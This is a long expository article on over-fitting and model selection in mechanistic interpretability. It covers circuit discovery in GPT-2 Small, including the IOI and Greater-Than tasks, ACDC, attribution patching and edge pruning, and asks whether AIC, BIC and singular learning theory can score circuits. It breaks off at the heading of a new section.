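# Model selection and over-fitting in mechanistic interpretability

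## Circuits, and how an explanation of a network can over-fit

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. The explanation is usually a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. For example, if a language model reliably picks the right pronoun, a circuit for that behaviour would consist of the few dozen parts, out of thousands, that produce it.

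Researchers nearly always find circuits by searching. They compare many subsets of the network, by hand or by program, on a limited set of prompts, and report one that does well. Statisticians call this model selection, and its characteristic failure is over-fitting, where the chosen candidate fits the data used to choose it better than it fits other data. Standard safeguards include tests on fresh data and penalties on complexity, such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Whether these safeguards work for circuits depends on how researchers score a circuit and how chance can affect the search when the network itself is fixed.

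### The running example: indirect object identification

Much of the literature uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so researchers can draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small.

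The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, the raw score the model gives the correct name minus the raw score it gives the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

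Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Three classes are central to the explanation. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-Inhibition Heads pass this on and steer later attention away from the repeated name. Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To test whether these heads suffice, researchers ablate the others, which means replacing their signals with something that carries no useful information about the task. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on a signal having its usual average level. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used each signal's average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that there is a name at a given position but removes the information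 about which name it is. Another method, resampling, uses the signal that the same component produced on one other prompt, called the donor. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling and cite the argument that zeros and averages take the network too far from any state it could actually be in.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the network's output survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) for that of the circuit. Wang and colleagues found a gap |F(M) − F(C)| of 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's performance. (They ablated attention heads only. All the MLPs kept running, and the figure says nothing about what those contribute.) Later papers usually rescale the score as

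(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the chosen metric and ∅ stands for the model with every edge ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model and 0 that it does no better than an empty circuit. Values above 1 are possible, and they are a warning sign, since a circuit that outperforms the model does not describe it. Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they agree exactly and positive otherwise.

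A faithful circuit can leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough for the task. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, although it is only half of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small turned out to have similar redundancy. When the researchers ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

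They therefore added two criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both, so the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. In the toy case, choosing K = C₁ shows that the circuit is incomplete, because the circuit is then empty while the model still performs. Minimality requires that for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K for which removing v as well as K changes the result appreciably.

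The IOI circuit passed the minimality test, though removing some heads changed the result by as little as 1% of the original logit difference. It did less well on completeness. There are far too many subsets K to try them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one and did about as badly in the greedy search. The random and class-wise tests showed that this simpler circuit was incomplete, which measuring faithfulness alone had not.

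### How programs search for circuits

Conmy and colleagues describe the steps researchers follow to get results like this by hand. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide how finely to divide the network. They then ablate parts of it until only the necessary ones remain. They repeat the process with a slightly different dataset or division until they are satisfied with the explanation. Several programs now automate the ablation.

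ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and removes edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges in turn, replaces the signal on each with the donor's, and measures how much this raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If the rise is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently and runs the next test on the remaining graph. The result depends on τ and sometimes on the order of the tests. The best-known run used the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Using 100 prompts, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. For IOI, with 50 prompts from a single template, a threshold of 0.0575 left nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. A threshold of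 0.00398 left 443 edges and included several heads outside those 26.

Testing edges one at a time is slow because each test needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned it into a search procedure in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It scores each edge by taking the difference between the donor's signal and the normal one and multiplying it by the gradient of the metric with respect to that signal. This is a linear approximation to the effect of ablation, and it takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The procedure then averages the scores over the prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. The approximation can be rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that estimated and true effects were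 only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were too large by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

A gradient taken at one point is also misleading if the curve is flat there. This always happens with KL divergence, because the unablated model is exactly at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the normal and donor inputs. They found five steps sufficient. They also replaced the plain top-k list with a greedy selection, which gave more faithful circuits. They aimed for a circuit that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance with 1 to 2% of the edges.

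*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for a circuit as a joint optimisation over all edges. Each edge receives a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the normal signal passes, at 0 the donor's signal replaces it, and in between the receiving node gets a mixture. Gradient descent adjusts the masks while the network's weights stay frozen. One term of the objective keeps the KL divergence low, and another pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, every mask is rounded to 0 or 1. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, the method found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating Boolean expressions. The circuit's accuracy was 79.25%, against 82% for the full model.

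### What varies when the network is fixed

An explanation of a trained network can over-fit even though the network is a fixed function. Running the same prompt with the same ablation twice gives the same result, so there is no measurement error in the ordinary sense for the explanation to fit.

The variation comes from the prompts, the donors and the analyst. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) formalise this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For one prompt x and one donor x′, the effect of ablating an edge e is a number S(e, x, x′) that can be computed exactly. The effect differs from prompt to prompt, but a circuit is meant to describe the behaviour in general, so the quantity of interest is the mean of S over the population of prompts and donors. Researchers only have the mean over their sample. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects for every edge of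 GPT-2 Small on the IOI task and found high variability between inputs, even without the errors that approximations such as EAP add.

The search then uses these averages to decide which edges to include in the circuit. If an edge's average is close to the threshold, a few prompts can determine whether it is included. The circuit also depends on whether the analyst uses the mean or the median, averaged or donor signals, and EAP or EAP-IG, and on the pruning rule. When Méloux and colleagues varied several such settings together on the Greater-Than task, they obtained many different circuits from the same network.

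An explanation is over-fitted when its measured fit is better than its fit on new prompts or interventions of the kind that the claim covers. Fifty sentences from one template may support a claim about that template, but a claim about indirect object identification covers many other phrasings, and it may fail on those even if the fifty sentences represent their own template perfectly. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate resampling variance, where the circuit changes with a new batch from the same distribution, from rephrasing variance, where it changes with the wording. They attribute rephrasing variance to the model itself, in which differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits.

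Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how well circuits transfer in this sense in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded what chance variation in the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. One of the tasks asks the model which object is in which box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, a drop that more prompts about the first object would not have revealed.

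### Four sources of error

A good score can mislead for four reasons. They often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

The sample may be noisy. If an edge's effect has standard deviation σ across prompts, its average over n independent prompts has a standard error of σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. With 50 prompts, the error may well be larger than the gap between an edge's score and the threshold. The remedy is to collect more data and report the uncertainty. To measure that uncertainty, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, then reran the whole search on each to see how much the circuit changed. A better estimator also helps, and Wu and colleagues report that theirs, CEAP, substantially reduces resampling variance.

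Selecting from many candidates is a separate problem, because it turns small errors into a systematic one. An edge whose effect averages zero over all possible prompts will still have a measured effect slightly above or below zero on any given sample. If, for illustration, one such edge in a thousand cleared the threshold by luck, a graph of 32,000 useless edges would produce about 32 false members, almost half the size of the Greater-Than circuit. (Luck is an unlikely explanation for the Greater-Than run itself, since earlier researchers had already found all 68 edges by hand.) The same problem affects whole circuits. A search could return any of up to 2^32,000 subsets of edges, and part of the winning circuit's score comes from luck on the prompts used. This excess of measured over true score is the selection bias.

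The pool also includes what the researchers tried and did not report. Every further round with a slightly different dataset adds candidates, even if the final program run looks like a single test. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, raises the concern that interpretability findings from small sets of examples may reflect cherry-picking, and proposes methods for multiple hypothesis testing where researchers screen thousands of neurons. Using more prompts reduces selection bias because the scores are less noisy. But the winner's error bar is still too optimistic if it is calculated as if nobody had searched. Researchers need either to correct for the size of the pool or to score the winner on prompts that played no part in the search. Bhaskar and colleagues did the latter, dividing their data into training, validation and test sets. They describe this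 as a departure from the earlier practice of evaluating circuits on the examples used to find them.

Several explanations may also fit equally well. In the toy model with two parallel circuits, C₁ and C₂ have the same faithfulness on every prompt, so larger samples and held-out tests cannot separate them. In statistical terms, the right circuit is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of the available kind of evidence would settle which one it is. A different kind of evidence can help, such as the joint ablations of the completeness test, which show that the model uses both circuits. Without such evidence, researchers can report the rival circuits side by side or make a weaker claim. In practice, this problem is easy to confuse with a noisy sample, because a search with two equally good answers may return different ones on different runs.

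Lastly, the score used in the search may favour the wrong circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that when ACDC maximised the logit difference on the IOI task, it could reach values above 15, whereas the whole model scored 4.11 on their prompts. GPT-2 Small has heads that lower the correct name's logit, and a search for the highest logit difference discards them. The resulting circuit performs the task better than the model does, and so misdescribes it. Minimising the KL divergence from the model's predictions is safer, but even then ACDC recovered these heads only at very low thresholds.

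A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts for arithmetic with prompts for the box task and ran EAP-IG on the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, on held-out prompts. The circuits for the separate tasks scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own task, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Nearly all the edges of the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who thought the mixture was one task would have confirmed the circuit's faithfulness on new data and wrongly believed it was one mechanism. Testing on more prompts from the same mixture would not reveal the error, so a different score or a different test is needed. The score can also make a sound circuit look bad. Wu and colleagues argue that extremely poor scores on individual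 prompts often come from the way the score is defined.

Over-fitting by an explanation is different from over-fitting by the network. A network over-fits when training has adapted its weights so closely to the training examples that it does worse on new ones. An explanation of such a network may still be correct, in which case it would describe how the network retrieves what it has memorised. Conversely, GPT-2 Small makes almost no errors on newly generated IOI sentences, but a circuit found on 50 of them can still be over-fitted. Edge pruning most closely resembles network training, because it also runs gradient descent on a set of prompts. However, it fits the masks that make up the explanation, and these can over-fit while the network's weights stay unchanged.

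## AIC and BIC, and what it takes to score a circuit with them

AIC and BIC penalize models for complexity, so a larger model scores better only if its fit improves enough to outweigh the added penalty. Hirotugu Akaike and Gideon Schwarz devised them in the 1970s for models with parameters estimated from data, such as regressions. Circuits differ from these models, so before researchers can compute AIC or BIC for a circuit, they have to decide what its likelihood is, how many parameters it has, and how many observations their prompts count as.

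### Where the formulas come from

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. The analyst first finds the parameter values that make this probability as high as possible. Write ℓ̂ for the natural logarithm of that maximum, d for the number of parameters fitted and n for the number of observations. Then

AIC = −2ℓ̂ + 2d

BIC = −2ℓ̂ + d log n

and lower is better in both cases. The term −2ℓ̂ measures misfit. An extra parameter can only reduce it or leave it unchanged, which is why a penalty is needed at all. From eight observations upwards, log n is larger than 2 and BIC charges more per parameter than AIC.

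AIC estimates how badly a fitted model will do on new data. The loss on one observation is minus the log of the probability that the model gave it. The target is the average loss over everything the true process could produce, but the analyst can measure only the average over the sample, which is too low because the parameters were fitted to that sample. In a large sample and a well-behaved model, the fitted parameters beat the best possible ones by about d/2 log-likelihood units on the data used for fitting, and fall short of them by about d/2 on a fresh sample of the same size. The total gap is about d, which becomes 2d because AIC doubles the log-likelihood. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (Chen, Bu and Wornell, 2023) describes the same correction as the model's generalisation error, equal to d/n per observation.

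BIC starts from the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the model before anyone has chosen parameter values. This is the average of the likelihood over all parameter values, weighted by a prior distribution. Averaging penalizes a model with many parameters, since most of the values they could take fit the data badly. With n observations, the likelihood is appreciable only within a distance of about 1/√n from the best-fitting values. For a model with d parameters, that region has a volume of order n^(−d/2). The average is roughly the maximum likelihood times this volume, so its logarithm is roughly ℓ̂ − (d/2) log n, and multiplying by −2 gives BIC.

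This argument requires the log-likelihood to be approximately quadratic near its peak and the prior over the parameters to be smooth there (Drton and Plummer, 2013, *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*). The approximation also drops every term that does not grow with n, including that prior. If the analyst considers all the candidates equally probable beforehand, the one with the lowest BIC is approximately the most probable given the data.

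The two criteria can disagree on very simple data. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. A fair coin has no free parameter, and its −2ℓ̂ is 138.6. A coin of unknown bias has one, fitted as 0.6, and its −2ℓ̂ is 134.6. The improvement of 4.0 is more than AIC's penalty of 2 but less than BIC's penalty of log 100, or 4.6, so AIC selects the biased coin and BIC the fair one. The exact calculation, with every bias equally probable beforehand, agrees with BIC, but only slightly, since the data are 1.1 times as probable under the fair coin.

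### What the criteria guarantee for a short list

Statisticians know a good deal about how AIC and BIC behave on a short list of candidates fixed in advance, and much of it depends on whether the list contains the true model. *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) reviews these results. BIC is consistent, meaning that if the true model is on the list, the probability of selecting the smallest true candidate approaches 1 as the sample size n grows. AIC is not consistent. A useless extra parameter lowers −2ℓ̂ by a random amount that approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. That amount exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 about 16% of the time, however large the sample. It exceeds BIC's penalty of log n about 1.3% of the time at n = 500 and 0.2% at n = 10,000.

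If none of the candidate models is true, AIC has the advantage because, in large samples, the model it chooses predicts about as well as the best candidate. BIC may choose a model that predicts worse, because its heavier penalty excludes small but real effects.

A simulation by Ding and his co-authors shows the size of these differences. They generated 100 time series of 500 points and chose how many past values to use for predicting the next one. They measured efficiency by dividing the best candidate's avoidable prediction loss by that of the chosen candidate. When three past values determined the series, apart from noise, BIC chose 3.01 on average and AIC chose 3.95, with efficiencies of 0.99 and 0.78. When no finite number of past values was correct, AIC's efficiency was 0.77 and BIC's was 0.56. AIC also did better, by 0.71 to 0.55, when the true number was ten. The true model was among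 the candidates in that case, but 500 points were too few to estimate its ten coefficients well.

Ding and colleagues cite a proof that any consistent selection procedure must be suboptimal in its worst-case rate of prediction error, so the analyst has to decide what the selection is for. If chance decides which of several nearly equal models is selected, the result does no harm to prediction but is misleading about how the data arose. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) makes a related point by decomposing prediction error into noise, bias and estimation variance. A wrong model can predict better than the correct one if leaving something out adds less error through bias than estimating it would add through variance.

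BIC's consistency concerns the smallest *true* candidate. When researchers score circuits by how well they reproduce a network's output, the full network is true by construction. This complicates the case for preferring BIC to AIC on the grounds that a circuit is a claim about mechanism.

The guarantees have further conditions. Both derivations assume independent observations and far fewer parameters than observations. A corrected version of AIC, AICc, adds a term for small samples. Neither formula explicitly accounts for the possibility that every candidate is wrong. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) generalises both formulas to cover that case. The list of candidates also has to be short, because a long list needs the extra penalty that extended BIC adds.

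### A likelihood for a circuit

Repeated searches found no published study that selects language-model circuits by AIC or BIC, although the latest search covered only preprints from 2025 onwards. That search did find uses in other fields. For example, *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos, 2025) compares criteria for choosing the terms of an equation of motion. Without a precedent for circuits, the inputs for scoring them have to come from first principles.

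The most natural likelihood measures how well the circuit predicts the full network's output. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For each of n prompts, the analyst samples one token from the full network's distribution, then ablates everything outside the circuit and records the log probability the circuit gives that token. The circuit's log-likelihood is the sum of these n log probabilities.

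*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) uses the standard identity that a model's average log loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence from that distribution to the model. Here the full network defines the true distribution, so the expected misfit, the expected value of −2 times the log-likelihood, is 2n(H + KL). The entropy H is the same for every circuit, so comparisons between circuits depend only on 2n times the KL divergence.

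For example, suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and the circuit gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is about 0.0367, so a thousand such prompts contribute twice their summed divergence, or about 73, to the misfit. Both distributions are available in full, so the analyst can compute the divergence directly instead of sampling tokens, which removes one source of noise.

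Other likelihoods have drawbacks. If the analyst uses the correct answers as data, the criterion can favour a circuit that does the task better than the network does. Conmy and colleagues found this fault when ACDC maximised the logit difference. The analyst could instead treat the circuit's logit difference as the network's plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The misfit is then the sum of squared errors divided by σ². But the network's logit difference on a given prompt has no noise, so the analyst has to make σ up. Halving σ quadruples the misfit and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the choice of σ can determine which circuit is selected.

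Under resampling ablation, the circuit's output depends on the donor prompt. The analyst can average the circuit's probabilities over donors and then take the logarithm, or take the logarithm for each donor and then average. Averaging the probabilities first always gives an equal or lower misfit, but it can hide large variation in the circuit's output across donors. The two methods may also rank circuits differently.

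### Counting parameters when nothing is fitted

A circuit is a subset of the network's edges. Its weights come from the network's training, and the analyst estimates none of them from the prompts. A specified circuit therefore has no free parameters, so d is 0 in both AIC and BIC. Only the misfit term remains, and no circuit can score better than the full network.

BIC's derivation does not support using a penalty of log n per edge to restore the balance. The log n comes from a continuous parameter whose plausible range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as data accumulate, but an edge that is either kept or dropped has no such range.

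A Bayesian can still prefer small circuits, but the preference has to come from the prior. Suppose each edge independently has a prior probability π of belonging to the circuit. On the scale of −2 times the log probability, every included edge then costs an extra 2 log((1 − π)/π). For π = 1% that is 9.2, and it stays at 9.2 however many prompts the analyst runs. Charging log n per edge is equivalent to setting (1 − π)/π equal to √n, which makes π about 4.3% at 500 prompts, 1% at 10,000 and 0.3% at 100,000. In other words, the analyst would have to consider each edge less plausible beforehand simply because they had generated more prompts. (Description-length methods also charge for naming the edges, in bits.)

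AIC's penalty of 2 per edge is no better justified, because it corrects for the tuning of continuous parameters, and a fixed circuit has had none. The number of edges in the selected circuit also doesn't measure selection bias, which depends on the whole pool of candidates.

In the equations that Gerardos studies, by contrast, each term has a coefficient that the analyst estimates, so counting terms also counts fitted parameters. Some interpretability tools also have fitted parameters. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal signals. GPT-2 Small's main signal has 768 numbers at each position, so a linear probe for a yes-or-no property has 769 parameters, including the intercept. With enough independent examples, a penalty per parameter makes sense.

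The parameter count is less obvious for learned masks. Edge pruning fits a mask value for every edge of the graph, including the edges it drops, so it fits far more parameters than the final circuit has edges. But it rounds the masks at the end, so the circuit it returns has no continuous parameters.

Alignment maps also make the parameter count ambiguous. An alignment map is a learned change of coordinates that matches directions in the network's internal signals to the variables of a proposed algorithm. A full rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, but if the explanation uses only one of the rotated directions, 767 numbers specify it and the rest of the rotation does not affect the fit. At n = 10,000, the BIC penalty for the same explanation would be about 2.7 million with the first count and about 7,100 with the second.

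### What counts as an observation

In most sciences, the difficulty of collecting data limits the sample size, but generating prompts from templates takes almost no effort. Wang and colleagues evaluated GPT-2 Small on 100,000 IOI sentences and could as easily have used a million. Since the misfit grows in proportion to n and the BIC penalty only in proportion to log n, the balance between fit and simplicity depends on how many prompts the analyst chooses to generate.

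It is also unclear what n should count. If the analyst scores 20 tokens in each of 100 prompts, n could be 100 or 2,000. Tokens in the same prompt share its names, topic and phrasing, so a circuit that gets one wrong will often get others in that prompt wrong.

Statisticians have the same problem with repeated measurements on the same people. *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021) reports that the R packages nlme and lme4 use the logarithm of the total number of measurements in the BIC penalty, while Monolix and saemix use the logarithm of the number of subjects. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, the penalty per parameter would be 7.6 if we count tokens and 4.6 if we count prompts.

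One remedy is an effective sample size, which discounts correlated observations. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) describes several versions. In one, for a type of regression, each group contributes the sum of the entries of its inverse correlation matrix. If every pair of observations in a group of m has correlation ρ, that sum is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Twenty tokens with a correlation of 0.5 then count as 1.9 observations, and the 100 prompts as 190.

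Prompts from one template form a group in the same way. Suppose an analyst writes 100 sentences from each of 15 templates, and the circuit's errors within a template have a correlation of 0.1. By the same formula, the 1,500 sentences count as about 138 independent ones. More sentences from those templates would hardly help, because the effective count cannot exceed 150. For a claim about indirect object identification in general, the number of templates matters more than the number of sentences. The formula only supplies a value for n. BIC's penalty multiplies log n by the number of fitted parameters, so it is still zero for a circuit that has none.

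### An example with three candidates

The following invented example ignores the objection to counting edges. Circuit A has 10 edges and an average KL divergence of 0.02 per prompt. Circuit B has 30 edges and a divergence of 0.005. The full network has 100 edges and a divergence of 0. For n independent prompts, the score is 2n × KL + (edges × log n).

| Candidate | Edges | KL per prompt | Score at n = 500 | Score at n = 10,000 | Score at n = 100,000 |
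|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 10 | 0.02 | 82 | 492 | 4,115 |
| Circuit B | 30 | 0.005 | 191 | 376 | 1,345 |
| Full network | 100 | 0 | 621 | 921 | 1,151 |

A has the lowest score with 500 prompts, B with 10,000 and the full network with 100,000. The lowest score passes from A to B at about 5,800 prompts, and from B to the full network at about 79,000. Two analysts could therefore compare the same three candidates on the same network, make no mistakes, and still report different results, A with 5,000 prompts and B with 6,000.

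AIC has a smaller penalty, 2 per edge, so the same switches happen earlier, at about 1,300 and 14,000 prompts. Without a penalty on edges, the full network scores best from the first prompt.

The full network eventually gets the lower score whatever the particular numbers are. Suppose a circuit has k edges and a divergence δ greater than zero, and the full network has K edges. The full network scores lower once 2nδ exceeds (K − k) log n. Because n grows faster than log n, this always happens for large enough n, however small δ is. BIC is designed to find the smallest candidate that reproduces the network exactly, so it eventually rejects any explanation that is inexact because it simplifies something.

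Scientists met the same difficulty long before neural networks. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) quotes Joseph Berkson's 1938 observation that a chi-square test will reject the normal curve for about 200,000 real measurements of anything. The paper's own example is the blood pressure of 1,239 women. The data look close to normal on a plot except in the tails, yet a standard test rejects normality with a p-value of 0.0016.

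They also test two tables of counts for independence between the row and column variables. A table of eye colour against hair colour for 592 people gives a chi-square statistic of 138, and a table of family size against income for 25,263 families gives 569. The second table is much closer to independence, but its statistic is four times as large because it has more data.

### Choosing for a stated tolerance

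Researchers who don't need an exact explanation could state in advance how much error they will accept and then take the smallest circuit within that limit. With a tolerance of 0.03 per prompt they would choose A, with 0.01 they would choose B, and with 0.001 they would need the full network. The number of prompts would then affect only how precisely they know each circuit's divergence. Hanna and colleagues took roughly this approach when they aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

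BIC has its own tolerance, which shrinks as the sample size grows. Dividing the score by 2n shows that adding an edge is worthwhile if it reduces the divergence by at least log n/(2n). This tolerance is 0.0062 at 500 prompts and 0.00006 at 100,000. In the example, B is best at any tolerance between 0.00007 and 0.00075 per edge, so an analyst who fixes a tolerance in that range gets B at every sample size.

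The hard part is justifying the number. Lindsay and Liu trace the idea of a tolerance zone to a 1954 paper by Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who gave little guidance on how wide the zone should be. A KL divergence of 0.01 means little to most people by itself, but a standard inequality converts it into a limit on differences in probability. If the average divergence is KL, the probabilities that the circuit and the network give to any set of tokens differ on average by at most √(KL/2). The bound is 10 percentage points for A and 5 for B. Whether 5 points is acceptable depends on how the explanation will be used.

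Lindsay and Liu propose expressing the error as a sample size. Their credibility index N\* is the number of observations at which a test at the 5% level would reject the model half the time. For the blood-pressure data it is 315, so samples much smaller than that are hard to tell from normal ones. It is 32 for the table of eye and hair colour and 425 for the table of family size and income, so the index ranks the two tables correctly. For likelihood-ratio tests, the index is approximately a chi-square cut-off divided by twice the KL divergence. With one degree of freedom, chosen for illustration, that gives 96 prompts for circuit A and 384 for circuit B.

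*On approximate validation of models* (2019) points out that estimating the index by subsampling takes a lot of computation and can never give a value above the original sample size. Neither is much of an obstacle for circuits, because analysts can generate more prompts and compute the divergence directly.

A tolerance on the average can hide large errors on rare prompts, which matters more for an explanation. B's average of 0.005 could come from small errors on every prompt, or from a divergence of 0.5 on one prompt in a hundred and perfect agreement on the rest. In the second case, the circuit lacks whatever the network uses for those rare prompts. The analyst could also set a limit for the worst group of prompts. A tolerance doesn't remove selection bias either, because the circuit that wins a search may meet the limit by luck.

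### Why raw parameter counts mislead in neural networks

Even where there are fitted parameters, counting them can give the wrong penalty. BIC's derivation assumes a regular model, in which different parameter values always give different predictions and the likelihood falls in every direction from its peak. Formally, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls, must be positive definite. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so statisticians call them singular models. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output.

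Drton and Plummer simulated data to test a three-parameter model, a mixture of two bell curves with unknown centres and an unknown mixing proportion. They computed the marginal likelihood by brute force for sample sizes n from 50 to 100. When the data came from two well-separated curves, twice the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the truth, fell by 2.98 for each unit of log n, close to the 3 that BIC predicts. When the data came from a single curve, it fell by only 1.62, and theory gives 1.5 for large samples. The model can fit a single curve by setting the two centres equal, which leaves the mixing proportion free, or by giving one curve no weight, which leaves its centre free. Because many parameter values fit equally well, less of the prior falls on bad fits, and BIC's penalty is about twice as large as it should be.

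Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces d/2 with a learning coefficient λ. For a large class of singular models, minus the log marginal likelihood is approximately

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at the best parameter values. The coefficient describes how fast the good region of parameter space shrinks. The share of the prior whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε. In a regular model the good region is an ellipsoid, λ equals d/2, and the formula reduces to BIC. In a singular model with a smooth, positive prior, λ lies between 0 and d/2. It is 3/4 for the mixture fitted to a single curve and 3/2 when there really are two.

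This is circular, because the penalty for the two-curve model depends on whether there are two curves, which is what the analyst wants to find out. Watanabe avoids the problem with the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. The analyst raises the likelihood to the power 1/log n, which flattens it, and combines it with the prior to get a broad distribution over parameter values. WBIC is the average total loss over that distribution. At power β, the average loss exceeds its minimum by about λ/β, so setting β = 1/log n makes the excess about λ log n, and the analyst doesn't need to know λ. Watanabe proves that WBIC matches the negative log marginal likelihood to leading order, under technical conditions that include independent samples.

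Drton and Plummer use another solution, called sBIC. They calculate the penalty for each simpler model that might be the true one, then average the results with weights that depend on the data. This requires values of λ, or bounds on them, which mathematicians have worked out for only some families of models. WBIC doesn't require these values, but it needs an explicit prior and a lot of random sampling. *Discussion of: "A Bayesian information criterion for singular models"* (2016) reports that WBIC can be sensitive to the prior and tends to overestimate the evidence for Gaussian mixtures, especially in small samples. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) proposes another criterion, meant to be more stable than sBIC or WBIC. AIC also has a counterpart for singular models, called WAIC, which *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) relates to WBIC.

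All these criteria assume that the sample grows while the model stays the same size. Chen and colleagues study models whose number of parameters grows in proportion to the sample. The loss of such models on new data can fall again once they are large enough to fit their training data perfectly, which the classical AIC and BIC do not capture. In their experiments, a version of AIC adapted to this setting tracks the second fall, while versions of BIC do not, and the result depends heavily on the prior. In this setting, choosing a model by the probability it assigns to the data is therefore quite different from choosing it by its accuracy on new data.

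A better penalty for fitted parameters still does not penalise edges. WBIC also averages over a distribution of parameter values, and a circuit that keeps the network's weights has no such distribution. An undated page of project documentation, *MDL / Singular Learning Theory*, comes closest to applying the theory to circuits. It proposes estimating a learning coefficient for each component of a circuit by adding noise to that component's weights and measuring how much the loss rises. It suggests that a low value indicates a specialised component and a high value one with several functions or redundancy, but it reports no results. The link between a high value and redundancy is doubtful, because in Watanabe's theory redundant parameters lower the coefficient. The estimate would also describe the network's weights near their trained values, so researchers could not use it to tell which of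 two circuits better explains a behaviour.

Alignment maps are a more promising use. The rotation with 294,528 parameters is singular in this sense because only one of its directions affects the fit. If the data otherwise determine that direction well, λ is about 767/2, and a penalty based on λ applies only to that direction.

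## What changes when the circuit is the best of a large pool

AIC and BIC have no term for the number of candidates. A circuit gets the same score whether the analyst compared it with two others or with two million, although the best of two million is much more likely to have scored well by chance. This effect is easiest to calculate for a regression, because each edge then has a fitted coefficient and the theory behind both criteria applies.

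### A regression in which no edge matters

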